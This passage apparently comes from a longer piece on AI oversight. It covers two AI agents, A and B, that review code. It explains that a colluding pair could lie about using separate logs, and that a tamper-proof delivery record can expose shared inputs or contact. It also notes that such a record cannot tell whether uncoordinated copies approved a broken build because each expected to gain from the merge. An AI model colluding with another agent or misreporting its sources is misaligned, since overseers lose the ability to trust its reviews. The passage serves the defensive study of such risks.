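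The record is also unreliable if A and B report their own sources, since a compromised pair can claim to have used separate logs and an honest language model may make mistakes about what it read. The software that delivers the files and messages should therefore keep the record where the agents cannot alter it. This record can show that A and B read the same corrupted file or exchanged messages before reporting. But if two copies with no contact both passed a broken build, it cannot show whether they missed the defect or each expected to gain from the merge.
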